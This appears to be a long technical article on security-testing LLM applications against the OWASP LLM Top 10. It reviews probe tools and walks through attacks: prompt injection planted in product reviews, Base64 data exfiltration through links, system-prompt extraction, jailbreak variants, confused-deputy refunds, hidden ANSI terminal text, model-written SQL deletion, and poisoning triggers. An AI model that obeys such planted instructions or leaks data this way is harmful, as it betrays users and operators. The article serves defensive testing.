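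Fake data should also have the same format as the real data it represents, so a fake card number should look like a card number. Maiorano's fully defended server has a scrubber that removes credentials and personal data by matching patterns, and even a perfectly working scrubber of this kind would let a random word through. But a scrubber that catches every fake card number may still miss a customer's complaint about a medical condition, which has no fixed format.

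A random string planted in the system prompt is poor at detecting paraphrased leaks, because a model that summarises the prompt will probably leave out a meaningless code. A tester can instead plant an invented fact, such as a special returns desk for a kettle that the shop doesn't sell. If the assistant mentions the desk to someone who hasn't asked about that kettle, it has disclosed that part of the prompt, even if the wording differs.

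Data can also leave in a form that a simple text search won't find. Keysight's *Understanding The Link Trap Prompt Injection Attack* describes an attack in which the assistant summarises the conversation, encodes the summary in Base64 and puts it in a link, which sends the data to the attacker when the user clicks it. To catch this, the tool has to decode any encoded text in the reply before looking for the canary.

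A tool that decodes the link may still miss the leak if it looks for an exact match. In Keysight's worked example, a customer mentions a 16-digit card number earlier in the chat, and the link decodes to the same number with its first two digits swapped. Keysight doesn't explain the difference, which could be the model's mistake or a typing error. Planting several canaries in each record makes it less likely that one such error will hide the leak.

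Keysight has added seven Link Trap attacks to BreakingPoint that use invented bank details, health records and other personal data. Keysight scripts both sides of the conversation, including the reply that leaks the data, so no model is involved.

### A hundred variants of one idea

A tool can produce many probes from a few templates. If Maiorano's engine sends 11 text probes to five endpoints, it makes 55 requests before any follow-ups. Sending each request in every combination of four encodings and three role-play wrappers would bring the total to 660. A vendor could advertise these as 660 attacks, although they would all be variations of the same 11 probes.

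JailBench, a Chinese-language set of jailbreak prompts that Srivastava and colleagues describe, starts with 540 harmful requests. Software rewrites each request 20 ways using known jailbreak techniques, producing 10,800 prompts.

The variants are useful because an attacker can also try many wordings and needs only one to work. But they aren't independent tests. If 100 prompts all ask the model to play a character without rules, and the developer trains the model to reject such characters, most of the prompts will fail together, and the tester will have learned about only one weakness.

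Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If $n$ tests come in groups of $m$ variants, and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the tests carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 variants of a single template and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only about nine. These correlations are illustrative, and the real value will depend on the model and the template.

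The correction matters for Maiorano's second experiment, which uses 60 templates and five paraphrases of each. Maiorano calculates the confidence intervals for the paraphrased jailbreaks as if 100 prompts from 20 templates were 100 independent trials, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

A clearer report would give the number of templates as well as variants, and how many templates worked in at least one variant. Each template should get the same number of tries, because otherwise the ones with the most variants will look the most dangerous.

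### Testing instructions hidden in content

None of the eleven probes tests indirect injection. Here the attacker and the person who makes the request are usually different people, so the test needs more preparation. In the shop, a tester could proceed like this:

1. Post a kettle review from an invented account, on a copy of the site or a page that real customers can't see. For an email assistant, the tester would send an email instead.
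2. Include a harmless instruction in the review, such as to look up a dummy order whose number serves as the canary.
3. Log in as a different invented customer and ask an ordinary question, such as whether the kettle is easy to clean.
4. Check the tool's log for a lookup of the dummy order.

In the last step, the tester has to check what the application did. Finding the order number in the answer is not enough, because the assistant may have quoted the review without obeying its instruction. A second review that contains the number but no instruction is a useful control, because it shows how often the number appears anyway.

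The tester also needs to know whether the application retrieved the review at all. New content may take time to enter the search index, and the search may prefer other reviews. If the assistant never received the instruction, the test says nothing about whether it would have obeyed. For one planted instruction,

$$P(\text{attack works})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

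If the search returns the review for 30% of customers' questions and the model follows its instructions in 20% of those cases, the attack works on 6% of questions. Pasting the review straight into the chat skips retrieval and presents the text as the customer's own message, which the model may treat differently from a retrieved document.

An engine that only posts to a chat endpoint can't run this test, because it has no way to plant the review, no second customer and no access to the tool's log. It could send the web request that posts a review, but somebody would have to tell it which form to use, how to log in and where to look for the result. The test wouldn't work on Maiorano's scripted servers in any case, because they have no retrieval index.

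Cymulate's product may have the same gap. Moran lists direct prompt injection as a technique for two of its four groups of scenarios and prompt injection, without specifying the form, for the other two, but doesn't describe a scenario that plants a document. Some defences also have this gap. Nayan and colleagues built a monitor that reads the user's messages to detect attempts to extract a system prompt, and they explicitly exclude attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools.

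Other testing tools do watch what an application does. One framework for testing AI agents observes their tool calls and the resulting state changes, according to an entry in the best-practices register of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. A tester would still have to plant the content and choose a question that retrieves it.

### Images, audio and memory

According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list extends prompt injection to attacks that cross between kinds of media and to instructions that persist in memory. A test suite of only typed prompts doesn't cover either.

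Many assistants accept pictures, and a model that can read a label in a photograph can also read an instruction in one. A filter that checks only typed text would miss the instruction. The shop's customers might upload photographs of broken kettles, so a tester could upload a similar photograph that includes a card printed with a harmless instruction, then check whether the assistant follows it.

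With audio, the result depends partly on where the application turns speech into text. A text filter can check the words if the application transcribes the recording before the filter runs, but not if the model receives the sound directly. A tester should therefore compare the results of sending the same instruction as typed text and as speech. Srivastava and colleagues also describe MIRAGE, an attack on models that accept both text and images. It uses a sequence of images to build a story over several turns, and obtained restricted content more effectively than attacks using text alone.

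Some assistants also store facts about a customer between conversations. To test whether an attack can persist this way, the tester plants a harmless instruction in one conversation, then asks an unrelated question in a new one and checks whether the assistant still follows the instruction. Persistence is especially worrying with indirect injection, because deleting a malicious document wouldn't delete what the assistant had stored from it.

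Memory can also spoil other tests. If a scanner runs all its probes from one customer account, something the assistant stored in memory during the third probe may change its answer to the thirtieth. Testers should clear the memory between probes or use a new account for each one.

### InjectLab's test files

People who test ordinary networks already share small attack scripts through Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary. *InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) is an attempt to do the same for prompts. It sorts attacks into 19 techniques under six headings: prompt injection, role override, execution hijack, identity deception, output manipulation and multi-agent exploitation. The design includes one test file for each technique.

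A file has five fields: an identifier, a name, the prompt to send, an example of a safe answer and an example of an unsafe one. The format is simple enough that a teacher or a developer could write a new case in a few minutes. Unlike a bare list of jailbreak prompts, it also shows in advance what a good answer looks like.

The accompanying software shows a menu and copies the chosen prompt to the clipboard. The user then pastes it into a chatbot and judges the reply. The published code doesn't display the examples of safe and unsafe answers, since it loads only the identifier, name and prompt. Howard says that the tool isn't ready for large-scale automated testing and describes the work as resting more on "structured conjecture" than on formal research. The paper reports no tests of how well the 19 prompts work.

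Later tools automate more of this. SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026) has an interface for choosing targets, running jailbreak and prompt injection tests, saving the evidence and comparing results between models.

InjectLab's format also can't fully describe an indirect injection test, because its single prompt field has no place for the document to plant, the account that plants it, the question that triggers retrieval or the action to look for afterwards. A reusable test would need all of these, along with instructions for removing the document. Much of this would differ between applications, so indirect tests are harder to share than a list of prompts.

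## Probes that test tools, spending limits and output handling

Maiorano's other six probes test the software around the model, three for excessive agency and three for unbounded consumption. None of the 17 probes covers improper output handling.

### Tools that strangers can list

Two of Maiorano's probes request the application's tool registry, the list of tools its model can call, from `/tools` and `/functions` without logging in. The third looks for tools with side effects, which change something instead of only retrieving information. It relies on their names, such as `send_email` or anything that starts with `delete_`.

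A tester might run these checks on any private page of a website. They don't involve the model, so one run is usually enough.

An exposed tool list is worth fixing because it shows an attacker which tools to target, but it is weak evidence of excessive agency. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google attributes the problem to actions that are too broad and poorly controlled, and tool names don't show how broad a tool's actions are or how well they are controlled. For example, `send_email` may only be able to write to the shop's own returns desk, while `update_order` may be able to issue refunds.

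The experiment has the same weakness. Maiorano's engine reported six findings of excessive agency on every server except the fully defended one, which was also the only one that required a login to read the tool list. A server with that login and no other defence would presumably have had no findings either. If the shop put its tool list behind a login but still let the assistant refund any order for any amount, these probes would find nothing. They would also fail a company that publishes its tool list as documentation but checks every call properly.

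### Testing the action

An attacker who knows about the refund tool still has to get the model to request a refund, and the shop's code then has to accept the request. A test of excessive agency should follow the attack until the code accepts or rejects the request. The test needs a sandboxed tool, an account with few privileges and a record of tool calls.

The sandbox should keep the shop's refund code and replace only the payment company, using a fake one that records payments and moves no money. If the tester replaces the whole refund tool with a dummy that accepts everything, the test no longer includes the code that might have refused.

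The tester then logs in as an invented customer who has one order and no special rights. The attack targets an order that belongs to a second invented customer. An administrator might be allowed to refund someone else's order, so a refund made from an administrator's account would not reveal a flaw.

The record should contain each call's arguments, its result, and the account that the code used. The account matters because a tool may run under the application's own login, which gives it trusted access to the order database without identifying the customer who made the request.

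Suppose the first customer uses a jailbreak to request a refund on the second customer's £80 order. There are three likely results:

- The model doesn't call the refund tool.
- The model calls it, and the shop's code refuses.
- The model calls it, the code accepts, and the fake payment company records £80.

Only the last is an unauthorised action. In the second case the attacker has fooled the model but gained nothing. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends designing for this outcome by having downstream systems check every request against security policy instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. The assistant's reply doesn't show which case occurred, since a model may claim to have issued a refund without calling the tool. The tester should also request a refund that the first customer is entitled to. If that request doesn't reach the fake payment company either,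 the tool is broken, and the absence of a request in the earlier test isn't evidence that the application blocked it.

The tester can also bypass the model and send the refund code the call a manipulated model would write. This shows whether the code checks who owns the order. Web testers have long done the same thing by changing the order number in a page's address to see whether another customer's order appears. It makes sense to run this test first, because if the code rejects the call, no jailbreak can get that refund through the tool.

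Some actions also need a person's approval. In OWASP's example, an application writes social media posts, and the tool that publishes them should include the approval step. A tester would call that tool without approval, then approve one post and try to publish a different one.

### Three ways to run up a bill

Maiorano's first probe for unbounded consumption requests an answer of up to 999,999 tokens. The second requests an expensive model instead of the application's usual one, and the third sends ten requests within a second. The matching budget controls cap answers at 4,096 tokens, permit only one model, and limit each IP address to five requests a second.

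On the scripted servers, a finding means only that the server accepted the request. Acceptance is weaker evidence on a real application, which may ignore a length or model name supplied by a customer and return a normal answer. The length setting is also only a maximum, so a model asked whether a kettle is easy to clean will usually stop after a few sentences, however high the setting. Providers also limit output length themselves. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens for each of its latest Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same maximum for that model. To find out whether a probe worked, the tester needs the provider's usage record, which shows which model answered and how many tokens it used.

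Token prices show how much these settings matter. If a request has $I$ input tokens and $O$ output tokens, and the prices per million are $p_I$ and $p_O$, it costs

$$\frac{I\,p_I+O\,p_O}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. Suppose the shop uses Haiku, and an ordinary question involves 3,000 input tokens, including the hidden context, and a 300-token answer:

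| Request | Cost | Multiple of an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, Haiku 5.5 | $0.00045 | 1 |
| Same question, switched to Fable 5.2 | $0.036 | 80 |
| 128,000-token answer, Haiku 5.5 | $0.064 | 143 |
| 128,000-token answer, Fable 5.2 | $5.14 | 11,431 |

To reach the cost in the last row, an attacker needs both flaws and a prompt that keeps the model writing. With the 4,096-token cap and only one permitted model, the same 3,000-token prompt can cost at most about a quarter of a cent. The price gap between models is often smaller than in this example. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, so switching from Sol to Astra multiplies the cost by four.

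A tester can check the cap by asking for 5,000 tokens and seeing whether the answer stops at 4,096, without having to spend $5.

### Why a limit on requests doesn't cap spending

Five requests a second is 432,000 requests a day. If each one gets a 4,096-token answer, the daily bill is about $1,000 on Haiku and about $20,300 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10 per million tokens. One IP address could run up that bill with all three of Maiorano's controls working, although the provider's own rate limits might stop it first. The burst probe tests only how fast requests can arrive, so this application would pass, while one that allowed 20 requests a second but cut each customer off at a dollar a day would fail.

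The cost of a single request also varies, because one message from a customer can require many passes through the model. On each pass the application typically sends the conversation again, along with whatever the tools have returned so far. If the first pass has $I$ input tokens and each tool result adds $r$ more, then $k$ passes use

$$kI+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}r$$

input tokens, leaving out the model's own messages. The second term grows with the square of the number of passes.

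Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Sonnet 5.5 and can search the web, and a customer asks it to compare the kettle with every rival on the market. The assistant makes 19 searches over 20 passes and writes 300 tokens on each pass. Each search adds 2,500 tokens, about what Anthropic estimates for an average web page. The input comes to 535,000 tokens and costs $1.07. The output costs another 6 cents, and the searches cost 19 cents at Anthropic's fee of $10 per thousand. The total is $1.32, compared with 0.9 cents for an ordinary question. Caching, which discounts text the model has already processed, would reduce the total to about 42 cents. The shop's gateway counts one request in every case, and no single output comes near the cap.

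Long reasoning has a similar effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output even if the customer never sees it. Anthropic's overview lists reasoning as always on for Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A short puzzle can therefore use thousands of billed tokens even if the answer is one word. An output cap can limit the reasoning in one pass, but if the cap is too low, the model may reach it before starting the answer.

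According to Invicti, a limit on request count is no longer enough by itself under the 2026 OWASP list, which calls for cost controls that account for tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent once it passes some limit. Maiorano's probes test token-based cost controls only through the length of a single answer, and don't test spending caps or circuit breakers.

A tester could give an invented customer a budget of 50 cents and connect the assistant to a dummy search tool that always reports another page of results. Recorded spending should stop close to 50 cents. The tester should then check that a second customer still gets answers. If all the shop's customers share one budget, an attacker can use it up and leave everyone else without an assistant. A cap set in the provider's account is also useful, because the gateway can't block requests sent straight to the provider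 with a stolen API key.

### Following the answer into other software

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as failing to adequately validate, sanitise and handle what a model generates. *Trusting AI Output?*, from the login software company Auth0, recommends treating the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input. An attacker who can't enter database commands directly may be able to get the model to write one.

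Maiorano left this category out because the flaw is in the program that receives the model's answer, and the scripted servers have no such program. The preprint proposes a new target that puts the answer into a database query.

For this kind of attack to work, the model has to write harmful text and the receiving program has to act on it. The tester can check the second step separately by replacing the model with a script that returns chosen text. The test needs something at the receiving end that records what happened:

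| Destination | Harmless test output | What the tester needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A command to delete an invented table | A disposable database that logs queries and gives the application its usual permissions | The table is gone |
| Browser | Code that changes the page title, and an image address containing a canary | An automated browser, and a web server that logs requests for the image | The title changes, or the canary reaches the server |
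| Terminal | Control characters that change the colour of text | A terminal program that saves both the characters it receives and the resulting screen | The colour changes |

#### A database

Keysight's *Exploiting AI-Agents* describes an application that turns plain-English questions into SQL database queries. A user asks to see customer records and to delete a table. The model writes SQL for both requests, and the application runs it if the developer set it to execute queries automatically. Keysight argues that a conventional web application firewall wouldn't flag the prompt, because it contains no SQL.

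Keysight's BreakingPoint now includes attacks that ask a model for queries to create, read, update and delete data. CyPerf has 12 database attacks, aimed at OpenAI, Gemini and Grok models. CyPerf's counters track traffic through the security device, so they don't show whether a database ran a query. In a deployed application, the application would send the query to its database, usually behind the device that CyPerf is testing.

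An application fails a security test if it runs a model-written command to delete a table for a user who has no right to delete it. Writing the command isn't necessarily a failure, since programmers ask for such commands every day. The same command could destroy the order history in one application and be harmless in another where the database account can only read.

Even with read-only access, a query can return other customers' addresses, so the tester should also plant a second customer's record and see whether the first customer can get it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers not to execute SQL from a model directly, and to use parameterised queries, in which the developer writes the command and leaves gaps for values. That works well if the model supplies only an order number, but if it writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect and much more depends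 on the database account's permissions.

#### A browser

If the shop's page inserts the model's answer as web code instead of plain text, an attacker may be able to run a script in the reader's browser. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. For example, a customer could get the assistant to write a script that does nothing in the chat window but runs on an internal page where the shop's staff review conversations, with the permissions of the employee reading it. The tester therefore has to check every page that displays the model's answers.

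Images need a separate check because browsers usually load them without a click. A tool that reads only the chat endpoint's reply can find a suspicious image address, but it can't tell whether a browser would request the image, since the page's security settings might block images from unknown sites. In the EchoLeak flaw, a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to put sensitive data into a web address. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, points out that the system that received the output, not the model, carried out the action.

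#### A terminal

Programmers often use LLM tools in a terminal, a text-only window for typing commands. Terminals treat certain sequences of characters, called ANSI escape codes, as instructions to change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes command-line tools that print a model's answer without neutralising these codes. Its test prompts try to make the model output codes that make text flash, change the window's title, clear the screen or hide part of the answer.

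Hidden text is the most worrying of these. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows it in text passed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Escape codes turn the text white, so the user can't see it on a white background but the model can still read it. The text would be visible on a dark background, so the tester should try more than one colour scheme and compare the saved characters with the screen.

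An engineer might read the assistant's logs in a terminal, even though the shop's customers don't use one. Embrace The Red mentions log files as another route for the attack. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list now explicitly covers terminals.

### Which of these are ordinary web tests

Most tests of the systems that receive a model's output are older than language models. Standard checks on a web service include reading a private list without a login, changing an order number, altering a hidden setting, sending a burst of requests, and looking for scripts in a page or commands in a database query. MITRE lists escape codes in its catalogue of common software weaknesses and notes that they can produce fake prompts as well as change colours. A web tester could run nearly all of these checks with the model switched off, and a team could repeat them with every release at little cost.

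The tester may still need new testing software to reach the flaws. A conventional scanner might submit a script through a search form and look for it on the next page, but a chatbot may rephrase the script, refuse to repeat it or display it only after several messages. Rapid7 lists improper output handling among the flaws that its LLM modules find, but doesn't specify which output destinations they cover.

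A team needs a model only to test whether an attacker can get it to request the refund, write the command or keep searching. These are also the only tests that need many repetitions. If the refund code already rejects other customers' orders, the team can reasonably run fewer repetitions on refunds and more on tools with weaker checks.

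## How the probes map onto the ten OWASP categories

The probes described so far test some of OWASP's ten categories much better than others. A tester can extract a system prompt with only a chat address, but cannot find out where the developers got their software packages by sending messages to the chatbot.

The table below grades each category by what a fair test requires. "Requests" means sending messages to the running application is enough. "Setup" means the tester must also plant data or record what happens inside the application. "Other" means the main evidence comes from another kind of assessment, such as an audit of files.

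| Category | Grade | Probe family | Access the test needs | What a positive result proves | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context exposure | Requests | Prompt extraction | A chat address, and the real prompt to confirm a leak | A user can obtain text meant to stay hidden | Hidden text that no probe asked for |
| Prompt injection | Requests if direct, setup if indirect | Jailbreaks, overrides, instructions hidden in content | A chat address, and for indirect injection a place to plant content | The model followed an attacker's instruction | Whether following it could do any harm |
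| Sensitive information disclosure | Setup | Requests for planted secrets | Invented customers with their own records | One user can obtain another's data | Real data in formats that the fake data doesn't imitate |
| Excessive agency | Setup | Requests for forbidden actions | Sandboxed tools and a log of calls | The application did something the user had no right to do | Tools and permissions that no probe tried |
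| Unbounded consumption | Setup | Long answers, expensive models, bursts, loops | Usage and billing records | One user can exceed the intended budget | Theft of the model by copying its answers |
| Improper output handling | Setup | Harmless code and commands in answers | A view of the program that receives the answer | That program ran or displayed unsafe output | Other programs that receive the same answers |
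| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Setup | Questions about restricted or planted documents | The retrieval index, and accounts with different permissions | Retrieval ignored a permission or returned a planted passage | Whether a thief could turn stored embeddings back into text |
| Misinformation | Other | Questions with known answers | An answer key that somebody has checked | The application gets those questions wrong | Every question outside the key |
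| Data and model poisoning | Other | Searches for odd behaviour | The training or fine-tuning pipeline | With pipeline access, that bad data can get through | Triggers that nobody has guessed |
| Supply chain | Other | None, apart from comparisons between versions | An inventory of components, and the files themselves | A component is altered or has a known flaw | Flaws that nobody has discovered |

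A tool given only a web address can test for hidden context exposure and direct injection fairly well, but its evidence for the other categories is weaker. For example, it might show that the application reveals its list of tools, but not that an attacker could use them to get an unauthorised refund.

### The five categories that Maiorano left out

Maiorano covers five of the ten categories: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and unbounded consumption. Maiorano designed the experiment to show which defence stops which attack, so each category needed a defence that could be switched on or off where requests enter the server.

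The other five categories depend on things the scripted servers lack. Supply chain risks lie in software inventories and registries, poisoning in the training pipeline, output handling risks in the programs that read the model's answer, and vector weaknesses in the retrieval index. Testing for misinformation requires somebody to judge whether an answer is true. Maiorano writes that each of these categories would need a new target, not just new probes.

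That's a good reason to leave the other five categories out of this experiment, but requests can still provide some evidence about them. For example, a tester can ask a real assistant about a returns policy and check whether the answer is right, which isn't possible with a script that repeats its input. The five included categories aren't fully covered either, because none of the probes tests indirect injection, which often depends on a retrieval index too.

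### Supply chain and poisoning

A supply chain review usually starts from a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in an application. Reviewers look up each component in lists of known flaws, and compare each file's hash or digital signature with the one its publisher released. Model files need a separate scan, because some formats can contain code that runs when the application loads the model. Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list recommends a separate scanner, ModelAudit, for these files. IBM's *OWASP Mapping*, which documents a testing tool called ARES, also takes the category to mean checking signatures and provenance, and marks it "not supported".

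The shop rents its model and can't inspect the files, but it can run the same probes on the old and new versions whenever the provider updates the model, as Promptfoo suggests. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 60%, the shop has good reason to delay the update. It still wouldn't know whether anyone tampered with the model, since an ordinary update could cause the same drop.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much prompts can reveal about poisoning. Jannawar (2026) holds that no tool that only sends prompts can test for poisoning or supply chain risks. This view appears in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis that presents a tool called AegisLLM. Promptfoo suggests looking for biased or inconsistent answers, which may be effects of poisoned data. Such answers are a reason to investigate, but models also give them for many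 reasons unrelated to poisoning, and a careful attacker would avoid causing them.

An attacker might train a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10{,}000^3 = 10^{12}$ possibilities. A million random guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

A company that fine-tunes its own model can run a much better test by simulating an attack on a copy of its training pipeline. A tester could invent fifty support conversations that give a wrong returns address for a kettle that doesn't exist, then submit them the way an outside contributor would. If the company's data checks reject the conversations, the defence worked. If not, the tester can train a copy of the model on them and ask it where to return the kettle.

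### Retrieval with several users

Many vector weaknesses appear only when users with different permissions ask about the same material. Suppose the shop's index contains public help articles and private staff notes. A tester can add an invented staff note containing a canary, then ask about it from a customer's account. If the canary appears in a reply, retrieval has returned a document that the customer had no right to read. Jannawar ran a test of this kind, planting random strings in the restricted documents of a test database and sending 20 prompts to an assistant connected to it.

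A reply without the canary is weaker evidence, because the search may have passed the note to the model and the model may have left the string out of its answer. The tester needs the retrieval log to see which passages the search returned. Asking the same question from a staff account also helps, because if staff can't retrieve the note either, the customer's result isn't evidence that the permissions work. Three kinds of user and five collections of documents would give 15 combinations to check.

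When several customers share a system, information can leak between them even if the search never returns another customer's document. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that attackers in such systems may be able to infer things about other customers' documents despite working authentication. A tester could check for this by asking the same question many times from one customer's account, adding a document to another customer's store, and repeating the question. A consistent change in the answers would suggest that the application doesn't fully separate the two stores.

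Promptfoo also has a utility that rewrites documents to serve an attacker's goal, such as extracting API keys. The tester adds the rewritten documents to the application's knowledge base and runs a scan. Promptfoo describes this test under vector weaknesses, but it also gives evidence about indirect injection and poisoning of the retrieval data.

### Misinformation without an attacker

A customer can get a wrong answer without any attack. To test for this, the shop needs an answer key of typical customer questions, with answers that somebody has checked against current policy. Most of the work is writing the key and keeping it up to date.

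The size of the key limits what the shop can conclude. If the assistant answers $n$ randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 100 questions, that is 3%, so a shop that receives 1,000 questions a day might still be giving 30 wrong answers a day.

Misinformation tests often measure whether a model can be prompted into producing falsehoods, rather than whether its ordinary answers are accurate. Jannawar's 30 misinformation prompts are designed to elicit fake news, forged citations and false history. Promptfoo's hallucination plug-in sends deliberately inaccurate requests and checks whether the model fulfils them. An assistant could pass all these tests and still tell customers the wrong returns deadline. Promptfoo recommends using questions with known answers to check specific facts.

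### Translating a scenario from MITRE ATLAS

Cymulate maps its scenarios to MITRE ATLAS instead of the OWASP list. ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use, while OWASP's categories describe what can go wrong in an application. A single technique can lead to several risks, and attackers can often cause the same risk with different techniques.

Moran lists four types of exploit. One is the "confused deputy", in which an attacker manipulates an AI agent into using its permissions for something the attacker isn't allowed to do. Moran maps it to two ATLAS techniques, LLM Prompt Injection and AI Agent Tool Invocation. In the shop, a scenario of this type might be a message that persuades the assistant to look up a stranger's order and reveal the address. It could count under as many as four OWASP categories:

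- Prompt injection, because the message changed what the model did.
- Excessive agency, if the order tool accepted a lookup that it should have refused.
- Sensitive information disclosure, if the address appeared in the reply.
- Improper output handling, if the application put the model's text into a database query without checking it.

The ATLAS labels alone don't show which of these happened. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an unofficial web page, groups tool invocation with both excessive agency and improper output handling. But all four of Cymulate's exploit types include prompt injection, so a buyer could put all 80 to 90 scenarios under that one OWASP category. Counting the OWASP categories that Cymulate's four types cover would therefore involve a lot of guesswork.

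The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Invicti reports that the appendix specifies the version of each framework. The mapping makes related entries easier to identify, but a tester still has to look at what a particular probe did.

Tools can also use ATLAS at different levels of detail. Cymulate refers to techniques, while Promptfoo can select tests by tactic, the attacker's broader aim, such as reconnaissance. Labels from conventional security can be broader still. Maiorano's sample jailbreak probe has the label T1190, the number in MITRE's ATT&CK for exploiting any application exposed to the internet, which could also apply to a database attack on a login form.

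### How garak and Promptfoo tag their probes

Each garak probe carries one or more tags. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, gives the example of a probe that checks whether a model will output the signature of the EICAR file, a harmless file for testing antivirus software. The probe has one tag for information leaks and another for adversarial examples. garak's command reference includes an option to group results by the OWASP list or by AVID's own categories, so the same run can produce two quite different reports. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* refers readers to garak's source code for the tags, and a user would have to check there which OWASP edition they follow, because the option's name doesn't include a year.

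Promptfoo's shorthand for the plug-ins in an OWASP category, such as `owasp:llm:06`, also omits the year. In September 2026, a month after the new edition came out, Promptfoo's guide still used the 2025 numbering, so `owasp:llm:06` selected tests for excessive agency. Some documentation is even older. *Injection*, a page from the web-scanner company Escape, links its output-handling test to an entry that was number two in OWASP's first edition. Number six in that edition was sensitive information disclosure, according to course notes from Loyola Marymount University.

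The groups also overlap. Promptfoo's "overreliance" plug-in tests whether a model accepts a user's false assumptions, and the guide lists it under poisoning, excessive agency and misinformation. The misinformation group consists of this plug-in and the hallucination plug-in, and the poisoning group consists of the same two plus tests for harmful content. An application that passes both the misinformation and poisoning groups may have passed largely the same kind of test in each.

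Other vendors assign several risks to a whole family of attacks. Giskard's *Data Privacy Exfiltration* lists both sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling for attacks that try to extract private data. These labels reasonably describe what might go wrong, but one successful attack doesn't prove that both weaknesses exist.

### What "covers a category" can mean

The published claims use different units:

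| Source | Stated coverage | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano | Five OWASP categories | 17 probes |
| Jannawar | Six OWASP categories | 279 prompts and a script that tests rate limits |
| Rapid7 | Six OWASP categories | More than 25 attack techniques |
| Promptfoo | All ten OWASP categories | Plug-ins, accuracy tests and a scanner for model files |
| Moran, on Cymulate | Four exploit types, mapped to MITRE ATLAS | Between 80 and 90 scenarios |

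These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the products. For example, Rapid7's 2025 announcement names prompt injection and improper output handling but not all six of its categories. Jannawar's prompts cover only five categories, and the sixth is presumably unbounded consumption, which the separate script tests.

The number of tests behind a claim also varies widely. For improper output handling, Promptfoo's guide gives one example, which asks for a web page and checks that the answer contains no script tag. Escape asks the model to repeat four pieces of code. Jannawar's thesis assigns 112 prompts to the category according to its full list of prompt files, but 82 according to its summary table.

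More prompts don't help much here, because the tests mostly examine what the model writes, not what other software does with it. Escape says it checks the reply for patterns and doesn't display it in a browser. One of its four pieces of code is a small sum in a template language, and Escape treats the correct result as a sign that the server ran the code. Proof that the server ran it would be better evidence than a pattern match, but a model can also do the sum itself.

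Of Jannawar's 112 prompts, 30 ask for harmful or off-topic content and 82 try to retrieve restricted information from a knowledge base. As the thesis describes them, none tests what another program does with the application's answer, so a single test that connected the application to a disposable database would reveal more about output handling than all 112. The 82 include the 20 canary prompts, which test retrieval permissions well, but the thesis counts them under output handling and claims only "indirect symptomatic coverage" of vector weaknesses.

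A buyer should therefore ask what the tool observes when a probe succeeds, how many distinct templates it has for each category, and which edition of the OWASP list it uses. If the tool observes only the chat reply, its claim to cover excessive agency or output handling is weak, no matter how many prompts it sends.

### A list of risks is not a test plan

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's list is meant to help developers and security staff set priorities. It ranks risks across many kinds of application, which is different from deciding what to test in one.

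Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026, even though the entry grew to include terminals and images that load automatically. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other risks, not to a decline in this one. A team that divided its tests by rank would have cut its output tests just when there was more to test. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it was near the top in OWASP's collection of incidents. Its final rank, seventh, combines those two results, neither of which was about the shop.

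Even full tests of all ten categories would leave gaps. According to Invicti, the list covers models as components of an application, and OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, where the model can act through tools and keep memories between sessions. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, so its developers should consult both lists. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP also publishes an AI Testing Guide and a GenAI Red Teaming Guide. A team that wants a test plan would do better to start with those guides.

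The plan should depend on what the application can do. The shop would probably start with the refund code, where a failure costs money directly, and then check whether one customer can see another's orders. It might test the internal page where staff read conversations next. A law firm whose program only summarises incoming email would start with instructions hidden in messages, and with links or images in the summary that could carry a client's secrets to the sender.

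## How a response is judged, and how the verdict goes wrong

Suppose a probe tries to get the shop's assistant to approve an £80 refund, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. I've refunded the £80." A person reading this would suspect that the attack worked, but a tool that treats "I'm sorry" as a sign of refusal would record the attack as blocked.

The tool can miss a successful attack, which is a false negative, or report a failed attack as a success, which is a false positive. All the common ways of judging a response produce both errors.

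### Four kinds of verdict

| Verdict | What the tool checks | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Whether the reply contains a listed phrase | The assistant refuses in words that aren't on the list of refusals | The assistant apologises and then complies |
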